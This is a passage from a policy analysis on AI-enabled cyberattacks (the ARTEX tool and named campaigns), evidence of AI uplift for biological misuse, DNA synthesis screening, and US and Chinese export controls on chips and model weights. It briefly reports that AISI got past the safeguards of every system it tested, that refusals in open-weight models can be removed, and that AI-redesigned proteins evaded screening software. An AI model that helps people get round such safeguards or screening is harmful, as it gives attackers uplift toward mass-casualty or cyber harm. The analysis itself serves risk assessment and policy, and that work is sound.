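The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with "minimal technical expertise" run complex attacks on several targets at once. Rohit Nambiar of Google likewise attributed the activity in Google's ARTEX report to "unsophisticated skids", meaning low-skilled attackers who rely on other people's tools. Cisco Talos found that beginners could create malicious tools with AI, but with limited capability and success, while advanced users got far more out of the same technology. The incident-response company Arete similarly judged in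 *Threat actor leverages AI to breach FortiGate devices* that AI made a campaign more efficient but did not replace technical skill.

These findings are compatible if AI makes it easy to start an attack but not to finish one. A beginner with ARTEX can try common weaknesses on hundreds of networks and may get into the worst-defended ones. That increases the risk, especially to small organisations that no skilled attacker would have bothered with. But the beginner would still achieve far less than Vapor Panda did with the same software and a similar model.

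Even the lone operator's failure is weaker evidence against autonomous attacks than it looks. His success rate by hand was at most 3 in 460, or about 0.7%. In one session his agent identified 84 servers running a product it wanted to attack, and judged only one of them possibly vulnerable. If it had attacked all 84 with the same chance of success as its owner, the probability that every attack failed would be:

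(1 − 3/460)⁸⁴ ≈ 0.58

An agent exactly as good as its operator would therefore have failed completely more than half the time. The agent and the operator also attacked different products, so the case does not show which was better.

The known cases probably overrepresent careless attackers. Unit 42 learned of the lone operator because his agent accidentally made its own files public. CrowdStrike read the South Korean attacker's records in open directories, and Google found the automated patch system on an exposed server. ARTEX is also easy to spot because it leaves its own name in files and accounts. These biases could make attackers who use AI look less competent than they are and exaggerate ARTEX's share of the total. A patient attacker who ran a downloaded model on private hardware with a custom framework might leave no evidence that AI was involved.

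## How far cheap AI lowers the barriers to biological design

Investigators have found AI used in many real computer intrusions, but Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* noted in February 2026 that nobody had yet carried out an AI-enabled biological attack. The evidence on biology comes from tests, and the results depend heavily on the task. AI has helped novices a great deal with answering questions and writing plans, but much less, and perhaps not at all, with laboratory work.

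### Language models and design tools

A general language model, such as Kimi K3, can explain biology, help someone plan an experiment and suggest why one failed. A biological design tool works on the molecules themselves. A protein model can propose a new enzyme, and a genome model can write the DNA of a simple virus that infects bacteria. Anyone can question a language model in ordinary words, but a design tool is of little use to someone who can't judge or test its output.

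AI agents may narrow that difference by operating specialist software for the user. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, found that agents could look up the genetic information needed for a design task but struggled to finish the design correctly.

Design tools vary enormously in what they cost to train. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an American open-weight language model that uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and learned from 23.8 trillion tokens. Its main stage of training therefore took about:

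6 × 23.4 billion × 23.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The same rule gives rough figures for Evo 1 and Evo 2, two genome models from the American research organisation Arc Institute and its partners. The figure for AlphaFold is based on its training compute, which was about a thousandth of GPT-3's.

| Model | What it works on | Training compute | Memory for the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam | Text and code | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 250 GB at 4 bits |
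| Evo 2 (largest version) | Genomes | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 80 GB at 16 bits |
| Evo 1 | Genomes | 1.3 × 10²² | 14 GB at 16 bits |
| AlphaFold 2 | Protein structures | 3 × 10²⁰ | Under 1 GB |

The largest design tools now take about as much computing to train as a mid-sized language model, but Evo 1 took less than a two-hundredth as much as Beam. A rule that applied only to very large training runs would not cover Evo 1. Smaller tools are also easier to run: Evo 1 fits on a good gaming graphics card, while Beam needs at least four data-centre chips with 80 GB of memory each. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* adds that a fairly small biological model can do specialised design work if its developers train it further on good data, so size is a poor guide to what such a tool can do.

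Many of these tools are free to download. RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, rated 57 leading tools in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). They placed 13 in the group of greatest concern, and 8 of those were fully open. Other people can get the fully open tools almost as soon as the developers have them, but they need training to do anything with the output.

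### The stages between an idea and harm

A biological attack has several stages, and failure at any one would end the attempt. Help with one stage matters only to someone who can complete the others or find someone else who can.

| Stage | Evidence that AI helps |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | Strong. Models outscore experts on written tests, and novices with AI do far better than novices without it. |
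| Design | Real for specialists, who have made working viruses of bacteria from AI-written genomes. Weak for novices. |
| Materials | Weak. In the largest trial, novices with AI asked for supplies sooner but chose the right ones no more often. |
| Laboratory work | Uncertain. The largest trial found no significant benefit overall and signs of a modest one at individual steps. |
| Delivery | No public trial seems to have tested it. |

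### Knowledge and planning

SecureBio, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, wrote the best-known test of practical biological knowledge, the Virology Capabilities Test. Test-takers must work out why an experiment went wrong and what to do about it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, while recent models scored between 55% and 61%. AISI found that experts with doctorates scored 44% on its own biology troubleshooting questions, while the best models scored almost 90% higher, or about 83%.

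Open-weight models also outscore experts on such tests. In November 2026 Reflection AI published results for Beam and 12 other open-weight models on four of SecureBio's tests.

| Test | Questions | Expert reference | Open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 107 | 21.1% | Up to 56.4% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 48.3% to 61% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 43.2% to 59.3% |
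| World-Class Biology | 96 | 14% | Up to 47.9% |

Three of the tests give credit only when a model picks every correct statement and no incorrect one, so guessing earns little. The comparison with experts is less direct than it appears in the table, because in some of the tests each expert answered only questions in their own field. Reflection AI also had an interest in the outcome, since it was deciding whether to release Beam.

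Reflection AI tested no closed models, so these results don't show how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The gap may be small, because the best open-weight score on the virology test, 56.4%, falls within the range that Hindustan Times gives for recent models, and experts scored about the same in both sources. But Reflection AI left out the questions with images and used a later edition of the test, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. We found no estimate of the biological lag in months like the one AISI made for cyber skills.

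The lag in this kind of knowledge may matter less for containment than the level open-weight models have already reached. All 13 of these models scored above the expert reference on the tests of human pathogens and molecular biology, and they could not be recalled under any agreement.

Most of the models also answer requests that a cautious developer would want them to refuse. Beam refused 64.6% of the 398 high-risk requests in SecureBio's BioTIER test. Two other models refused about as many or more, but the remaining ten each refused 35.9% or less. Even the higher refusal rates offer limited protection, since users of an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

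Developers of closed models take more precautions with models that have a similar level of knowledge. *BioTIER* (2026), the paper that describes the test, notes that Anthropic's safeguards reflect evidence that its models could plausibly help people with basic technical training pursue known biological weapons. OpenAI rates GPT-5.5's biological and chemical capability as "High". Google DeepMind places Gemini 3 Pro below its critical level but above its early-warning threshold. AISI got past the safeguards in every system it tested, but the expert time this took for biological requests rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart.

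Developers of open-weight models mostly look at marginal risk. Reflection AI judged that the risk Beam added was immaterial compared with other open-weight models. Meta reasoned similarly about its Code World Model, which performed at or below the level of comparable open models on biological tests, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026). Meta therefore thought an open release was unlikely to add to the risk of catastrophe. Both judgements may be correct, but neither addresses the total risk from successive releases.

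### What novices can do with that knowledge on a screen

A model's high score doesn't mean a beginner can get the same answers from it. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some novices had only the internet, and others could also use several leading models of 2025. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison.

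The models working alone often did better than the novices using them. The novices therefore got less from the models than they could have, because they asked poor questions or rejected good answers, and better training in how to use AI could raise their scores. The safeguards were not much of an obstacle, since 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

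AISI found that non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan compared with people who had only the internet. The increase in the success rate would be smaller than 4.7 times. If 20 in 100 people succeeded without AI, about 54 in 100 would succeed with it, which would still be a large improvement. AISI also confirmed in a laboratory that some of the plans its models wrote were feasible.

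Earlier studies found less uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists human trials since 2023. Two from 2024, one with 15 teams and one with 30 experts, found no significant uplift. In a later trial, participants scored 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as high with the weaker Sonnet 4. The increase is consistent with better models giving more help, but the tasks and methods also changed.

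A trial of open-weight models gave a much less alarming result. Reflection AI gave 20 people without scientific training five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, ten using Beam and ten using Kimi K3. Nobody did any laboratory work. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but one person who scored 56 accounted for about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's total.

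Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The low scores suggest that most beginners can't get a usable plan from these models in an afternoon. But the trial had no group without AI, so it can't measure uplift, and ten people per model are too few to estimate how often someone would do as well as the high scorer. That frequency matters because policymakers worry about the few who succeed, and the median score would be zero whether one person in ten succeeded or none did.

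### The laboratory trial of 153 novices

The best evidence on practical work comes from Active Site, another non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to both the internet and the leading models of mid-2025, and 76 to have the internet alone. The models ran without the safety filters that apply to ordinary customers.

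The trial ran from June to August 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory on tasks that model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a harmless one. They had goals but no instructions, and chose their own supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

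The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) did so, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though this narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the difference was larger and statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%), but excluding the others weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

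So few people finished the core tasks that Hong and colleagues also pooled results from the whole trial in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned in advance. The estimated chance of success at a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they stopped, and a larger share of them completed each of 21 of the 22 steps that the investigators tracked.

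This evidence neither establishes nor rules out a modest benefit. The interval runs from about a quarter fewer successes to more than two and a half times as many. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks proved much harder. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised success from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have missed a tripling of the odds, which would have raised success to about 17%, about a quarter of the time. The trial is better evidence against a very large effect, at least for novices using that summer's models.

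That was still less than most specialists expected. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Hong and colleagues report forecasts of 12% success with the internet alone and 27% with AI. One of the trial's organisers, in an account published by the AI testing organisation METR (2026), says the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

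The trial may overstate or understate what a real attacker could do. Participants had a laboratory and materials provided and never had to combine the tasks into one project, which made success easier. But they could not practise outside the sessions, and 40% of those with AI never gave the models a picture of their work. A determined person might spend more time, learn to use AI better and find help from others.

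### Is practical skill still the main barrier?

Some of what a biologist knows is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down, such as how healthy cells look or how to handle a sample without contaminating it. Michael Imperiale, a retired microbiology professor at the University of Michigan, told Hindustan Times that making a working virus is much harder than putting genetic material into cells and hoping. Experience also helps a researcher work out why a delicate experiment failed and what to change.

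The trial gives this view some support. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense if people learn manual work best by watching it. Participants with AI became less convinced over time that it was helping them, and those who used it more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

Besides lacking practical skill, the novices frequently got wrong advice from the models, according to *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026), which draws on SecureBio and RAND's study of their conversations. Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, had already told Hindustan Times that the answers often looked plausible but were wrong. Novices were poorly equipped to spot such errors. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, better models could solve it without improving anyone's practical skill,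 and Rodriguez and colleagues find that models from 2026 give more accurate advice than those in the trial.

Other SecureBio scientists go further. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so governments shouldn't count on inexperience for protection. They base this on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience rather than an experiment. One result from the trial fits their argument. More than half of the novices without AI learned to grow cells, a task that experts had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But very few people completed all three core tasks, which fits the argument much less well.

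AISI also reports that novices with access to a language model succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. The second result contradicts Hong and colleagues' finding about heavier use. But AISI gives no numbers or details of the studies' design, so it is hard to tell whether better models, easier tasks or something else explains the difference.

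Automation could also reduce the need for skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) describes AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn requests in ordinary language into experiments and run the equipment. Turner notes that people built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and fixed some of its failures. The experiments involved only DNA and RNA, not living cells. The person requesting an experiment may need less skill, but another person or company still has to provide it, and could also check what the request is for.

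AI can help people who already have the skill. OpenAI, for example, describes working with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, to have GPT-5 improve a routine laboratory procedure over several rounds of experiments. A trained team can test an AI suggestion and discard it if it fails, which most novices in the trial struggled to do.

Practical skill still seems to be a serious barrier for a lone beginner, but the evidence that it will remain one is weak. The only large trial used models that are now more than a year old, and its results partly reflect those models' errors. We found no laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, although Reflection AI says it has started some. No public trial shows how much AI helps experts with laboratory work, and experts need less help to reach a dangerous level of capability and could make better use of it.

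Running new trials as fast as companies release models will be hard. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. METR's account recommends a large trial about every six months, with quicker written tests in between, but acknowledges that this works only if a developer can strengthen safeguards after a bad result, which the developer of an open-weight model can't do.

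### What design tools have produced

In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used Evo 1 and Evo 2 to write complete genomes for phages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested about 300 designs, and 16 became working phages that infected and killed *E. coli*, according to Hindustan Times. This was the first time generative AI had helped write a complete, functional genome.

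About 95% of the designs failed, so the researchers needed a capable laboratory to find the ones that worked. They also started from a phage that has a very small genome and that biologists have studied for decades. The result doesn't show that the same models could design a virus that infects people, and the Arc Institute had left viruses of humans, animals and plants out of the training data. But further training can restore what such filtering removes, as Maiwald and colleagues found with protein models.

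Phages are also a good example of dual use, since doctors hope to use them against infections that antibiotics no longer cure. A ban on tools that write viral genomes would block that work too.

Design tools' scores on computer tests can be misleading. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that a model can pass some of these tests by picking up simple statistical patterns, such as sequence length, without learning much biology. The phage study is stronger evidence because the researchers checked the designs in living bacteria.

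Language models mainly affect how many people could attempt what experts already know how to do, while biological design tools mainly affect what new things experts could make. The risk from design tools involves far fewer people, but it is harder to prepare for, because a defence that relies on recognising known threats may miss a new one.

### Synthesis screening

A design on a computer does no harm until someone turns it into physical DNA or RNA. Most laboratories order this material from specialist companies, which can check what they are selling and to whom, a practice called synthesis screening. A seller typically compares each order with databases of genetic sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, and verifies the customer's identity. If something looks wrong, a specialist reviews the order and may ask what it is for or refuse it.

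Screening remains useful after a capability has spread because it doesn't depend on which model a customer has used, but it doesn't stop someone who already has the material or gets it by other means.

AI design tools can also make the screening itself less reliable. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, used openly available tools to redesign 72 proteins of concern. The screening software of the time did not reliably flag the results. The team told the software's developers before publishing, and together they developed a patch. The patched software caught, on average, about 97% of the redesigned versions most likely to still work.

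The team did all of this on computers, so nobody knows how many of the redesigned proteins would have been harmful. The fix is encouraging because it came before any known misuse and did not require controlling the design tools. But it protects only the sellers who installed it, and developers will probably need to repeat the exercise as design tools improve.

Whether a DNA order is screened depends largely on the company and the country. Many of the biggest sellers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen both orders and customers. The consortium has put their share of the world market at about 80%. Membership is voluntary, and sellers outside the consortium may screen less thoroughly or not at all.

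Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory, and by the end of 2025 few if any required it of every seller.

| Place | Rule | How far it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A 2024 framework for federally funded research, which the president ordered officials to revise in May 2025 | Buyers who receive federal research money |
| United Kingdom | Government guidance from October 2024 | Voluntary for sellers and buyers |
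| European Union | A Biotech Act that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 | Would make screening a legal duty once adopted |
| Most other countries | No specific law by the end of 2025 | Depends on each company's own policy |

The United States changed its rules on ordering synthetic DNA again in November 2026, and biosecurity experts gave the new rules "tempered praise", according to a report in *Science* listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Their effect on coverage will depend on whether they bind every seller or, like the 2024 framework, only some buyers.

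A rule on buyers can affect sellers in other countries, because an American university that must use a supplier that screens orders can buy from a foreign company only if it screens too. The rule doesn't cover a private buyer abroad who orders from a company in the same country. No treaty fills that gap, since the Biological Weapons Convention bans the weapons but doesn't require anyone to screen orders. Screening also adds costs, so a company that does it may lose business to one that doesn't until the countries where both operate adopt similar rules.

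## What one government can control by itself

A government acting alone can restrict chips, rented computing, access to closed models, the release of model weights, or how people use a model once they have it. In 2026 the United States acted mainly on chips and closed models, and China on weights. Each government restricted what its own companies supply. American companies design the best AI chips and run the strongest closed models, while Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models.

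### Chips and rented computing

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China but has licensed limited shipments of the H200, an older Nvidia chip. Until November 2026, these export controls applied mainly to shipments, so a Chinese company that couldn't buy Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips could still rent time on them in Southeast Asia (The Tech Portal, *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in*, 2026). One supplier, the Singapore company Megaspeed, runs data centres in Malaysia and bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years. American investigators suspect that Megaspeed also diverted chips to China, which the company denies.

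The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October that remote access would provide about 24% of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026 and 31% a year later. About three-quarters of the remotely accessed capacity is in Southeast Asia, according to UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips*.

On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued a rule restricting remote access to advanced computing, and it took effect three days later. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes two separate licence requirements under the rule.

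One American export rule covers computing used by companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide these companies with more than 12 million TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is the Commerce Department's measure of computing power, and 12 million is equivalent to about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Linked data centres count as one. A data centre that takes on such a customer after its chips arrive also needs a licence, and those that already had such customers got 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one.

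The other requirement depends on where the chips go, and covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the department sees a higher risk of chips reaching forbidden buyers. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies. In the five countries, a recipient with American headquarters or an American parent is exempt if the supplier sends the department monthly reports. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the requirement based on users has no such exemption for American operators. An American cloud company can therefore take chips to Malaysia without a licence, but it would need one to rent out more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company.

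The threshold allows a good deal of AI work. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that, so 750 H100s would do about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second. The table uses that rate, and its figure for the largest Chinese models is an Epoch AI estimate reported in ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology.

| Work | Operations | Time on 750 H100s |
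|---|---|---|
| Reading the 1.4 billion tokens that the planning agents took in during one Vapor Panda intrusion, with a model like Kimi K3 | 2.9 × 10²⁰ | 16 minutes |
| Training Beam (main stage) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 4 months |
| Training a model like the largest Chinese ones | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 years |
| Training a model with 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ | More than 10 years |

Running a model is usually less efficient than training one, so the 16 minutes could easily become a few hours. Training still takes thousands of times longer, so chip controls slow the training of large models much more than the use of small ones. An attacker could run Kimi K3 on 24 rented H100s, about a thirtieth of the threshold, and most attackers use smaller models. The restriction on remote access doesn't cover a gang from a country outside the embargo group, whatever it rents.

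Large Chinese developers are well above the threshold. Moonshot AI has an agreement with Alibaba for the use of about 20,000 Nvidia chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. But even they might not lose much time. Suppose the rule ended all remote access, leaving Chinese companies with 76% of their computing. If better methods keep cutting the compute needed for a given capability sixfold a year, the companies would make up the loss in:

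ln(1/0.76) / ln(6) ≈ 0.15 years

That is a delay of just under two months. The true delay could be longer, because the rented chips are often better than those in China and because developers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better methods. It could be shorter, because the department will consider licence applications case by case.

Any delay would also affect people who download Chinese models, including attackers. The delay would be shortest for improvements like GLM-5.3, which Z.ai says it made without training a new base model.

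It is also uncertain how well the rule will work. WilmerHale considers it unclear whether the department has legal authority for the whole rule. The department had advised that providing computing power was not an export and had asked Congress for a law covering remote access, but Congress has not passed one. The Tech Portal notes that Chinese companies were trying to secure overseas capacity before the rule arrived.

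Malaysia and Singapore matter most to enforcement, because American officials can't easily inspect a data centre there without local help. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that both countries are investigating whether chips that passed through Malaysia went on to other destinations. Malaysia is also considering a law to supervise data centres and their use of advanced chips. But it has an economic reason to be cautious. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, expects the American rule to reduce demand for AI computing across the region, according to *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026).

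### Access to closed models

The developer of a closed model can choose its customers. Although no law required it, Anthropic has kept Mythos Preview out of general release and offers it to selected organisations for defensive security work. This restriction keeps the model away from attackers unless they steal the weights or gain access to an approved customer's account, and it gives defenders time to find and fix flaws. That time is limited, because within about five months GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at developing exploits.

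*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a US Commerce Department directive of 12 June 2026 that required a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use Anthropic's Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. The department soon withdrew the directive. A 6 July bulletin from a Shenzhen trade office, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), lists the withdrawal among that week's news.

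The episode shows that a government can cut off a closed model almost at once, but that nationality is a poor basis for a restriction when a service can't verify it. Licensing named organisations might have worked better, since a developer can check them in advance. Foreign companies that had built products on Fable 5 lost access overnight because of an order from a government they had no influence over, which gave them a reason to prefer model weights they could keep.

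An earlier and broader US control, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). The Commerce Department never enforced it, and the November 2026 rule formally removed it.

### What China's draft would ban and what it would license

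On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. Consultation closed on 15 November. The ministries had apparently not adopted the changes by 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as a proposal.

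Only a temporary rule is in force. Since 16 October, it has required companies to register before exporting any technology on the draft list. The rule hasn't stopped open releases. DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered by 22 October and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to a state media account in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

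Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) counts 6 AI technologies that the draft export catalogue would ban from export and 17 that would need a licence.

The draft would ban the export of AI systems that generate malicious code and automatically change it to avoid detection. This ban would apply only to systems that meet set performance levels and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). The draft would also ban the export of some high-performance agents for those sensitive settings, models trained on what China classes as "core data", and certain technology involving disease-causing microbes, according to the ministry's statement in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026).

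AI tools for finding software flaws would need a licence but would not face a ban, presumably because defenders need them too. The same treatment applies to the core technology of frontier models, including weights, source code and training methods. According to ChinaTalk, a model falls into this group if it meets any one of three conditions:

- it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train
- it has at least two trillion parameters
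- it ranks in the world's top ten on a public measure, which could be overall performance, a specialised skill, usage, safety or training efficiency

The rule would not cover technology that is already public through an open release or academic paper. It also would not cover a Chinese company that lets foreign customers use a restricted model through an app, website or programming interface, since the model itself stays in China. The US directive of June, by contrast, treated online use by a foreigner as an export.

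Installing a restricted model on servers abroad would count as an export, and so would publishing its weights. But the ministry says an open-source release would get an automatic licence, and the company could export as soon as it reports. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, cautions that there is no procedure yet for automatic licences on technology. He notes in his newsletter that the equivalent for imported goods usually takes ten working days, and that officials could later use the system to delay or block releases.

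For now, an automatic licence would do little to contain a frontier model, because anyone could download the weights once the company had filed its report. The licence would, however, give the government advance notice of important releases. Officials could use that time to test a model, but the published plan doesn't require them to.

### The thresholds and the models attackers use

Attackers have mostly used DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, and one also used GLM-5.3. The conditions for a restricted model fit these poorly.

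| Condition | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10²⁶ operations | No | No | No |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Yes (2.8 trillion) | No | No |
| In a global top ten | Depends on the ranking | Depends on the ranking | Yes, by usage on OpenRouter |

No released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ operations by late October, and the largest had reached about a fifth of that. Only four Chinese models had passed two trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen. These are the models attackers can least afford to run themselves. A developer could also keep a model just below two trillion parameters.

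The ranking condition is the only one likely to cover a cheap model. In October, V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to AI models. The draft doesn't name a ranking, but Colville thinks the ministries could plausibly use OpenRouter's. However, the draft would exclude V4.1 Flash because it is already public, and a successor could get an automatic licence.

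The models covered by a top-ten ranking also change as the frontier advances. In Toner's terms, the ranking is a frontier target, whereas preventing misuse is a fixed-capability target. The eleventh-best model of 2028 may be far more capable than anything attackers used in 2026, yet the ranking condition would not cover it. To keep a particular ability from criminals, the draft would need a condition based on that ability, regardless of the model's size.

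The ban on malicious code systems comes closer because it depends on what a system can do rather than its size, so it could in principle apply to a small model that runs on a gaming card. It is unclear whether the ban would apply to a general model such as V4.1 Flash. The model can power ARTEX but also help write a payroll program, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal advise companies to consider a system's actual functions and intended use as well as its measured performance. A tool like ARTEX fits the description better, but ARTEX is already public.

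The draft may serve purposes other than containment. The commerce ministry cites the danger that non-state actors could obtain tools for attacking critical infrastructure. ChinaTalk sees much of the list as protection for Chinese intellectual property, and chip design and solar manufacturing have little to do with the danger the ministry cites. A commercial motive could explain why the draft gives so much weight to size and rank, which indicate commercial value.

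In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese agent start-up that had moved to Singapore, but China reversed the deal after a security review. Under the draft, a similar sale would need an export licence, so a company couldn't escape the rule by moving its headquarters. Developers that were never Chinese, such as Mistral AI in France, would remain free to publish.

### How Chinese developers responded

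Some Chinese companies became more cautious before the ministries had finished the rule. Ding and Anderson reported in Bloomberg in November 2026 that Alibaba released the latest version of its main Qwen model without the weights. Tencent removed some cyber functions from its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot AI took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

These changes followed the draft, but it may not have been the only cause. In August, two months before the draft was proposed, Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for a security review. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said publicly that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a level where they could cause real harm. Alibaba may also have had a commercial reason, since a company that keeps its weights private can charge everyone who uses the model. The draft adds slightly to that incentive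 because selling online access would not require a licence.

Withholding weights is a stronger measure than removing offensive cyber material from training, because someone with suitable data might be able to train the missing skills back into Hy4. Xiaojian Li, founder of the Chinese AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing the material was a good balance of cost and effectiveness but "not perfect".

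If Alibaba withholds a model and DeepSeek publishes one that is almost as good, an attacker loses very little. Even if all the leading publishers withheld their new models, attackers would still have GLM-5.3 and V4.1 Flash.

### The American tests and the open-weight exemption

The United States has done less about open releases. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary programme for companies to submit their most advanced models for government review. On 4 August, White House officials told American developers that the programme's tests would not apply to open-weight models from Chinese rivals, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. The Straits Times, which carried the report, adds that the government might never publish the framework, so outsiders can't easily check the terms.

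The exemption looks odd on safety grounds, because a problem in a closed model is easier to correct after release than one in an open model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for mandatory reviews of both. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, argued that regulation would strangle innovation and become obsolete within 48 hours. The government also wants to support American open-source AI, which mandatory reviews might slow down.

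The exemption may matter less than it seems. The tests were voluntary, and Moonshot AI had little reason to submit its models to a government that was accusing it of obtaining chips illegally. American officials can test any published model without permission, and CAISI has tested both Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. A test after publication can warn defenders but can't prevent the release. The United States would need cooperation from a Chinese company or from Beijing to change what that company publishes.

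### Whether export controls can work on published weights

American export rules generally don't apply to technology that anyone can obtain freely. The AI Diffusion Rule followed the same principle by covering only closed models, and China's draft has a similar exclusion. The principle is also practical, because a licence requirement does little to stop a buyer who can freely download the product.

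Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only "at the right chokepoints". A government can act before publication, while the developer still has the only copy. The United States could do this with an American developer, but not with China's Moonshot AI. After publication, a government can still restrict the chips used to train the next model, or the companies that host the current one.

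A source at a leading Chinese laboratory told Nikkei Asia that they feared an American ban on Chinese open-weight models, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (2026). Such a ban could affect Z.ai, whose models are available on Amazon's cloud service. It could also lead some attackers to move from large American hosts to less careful ones.

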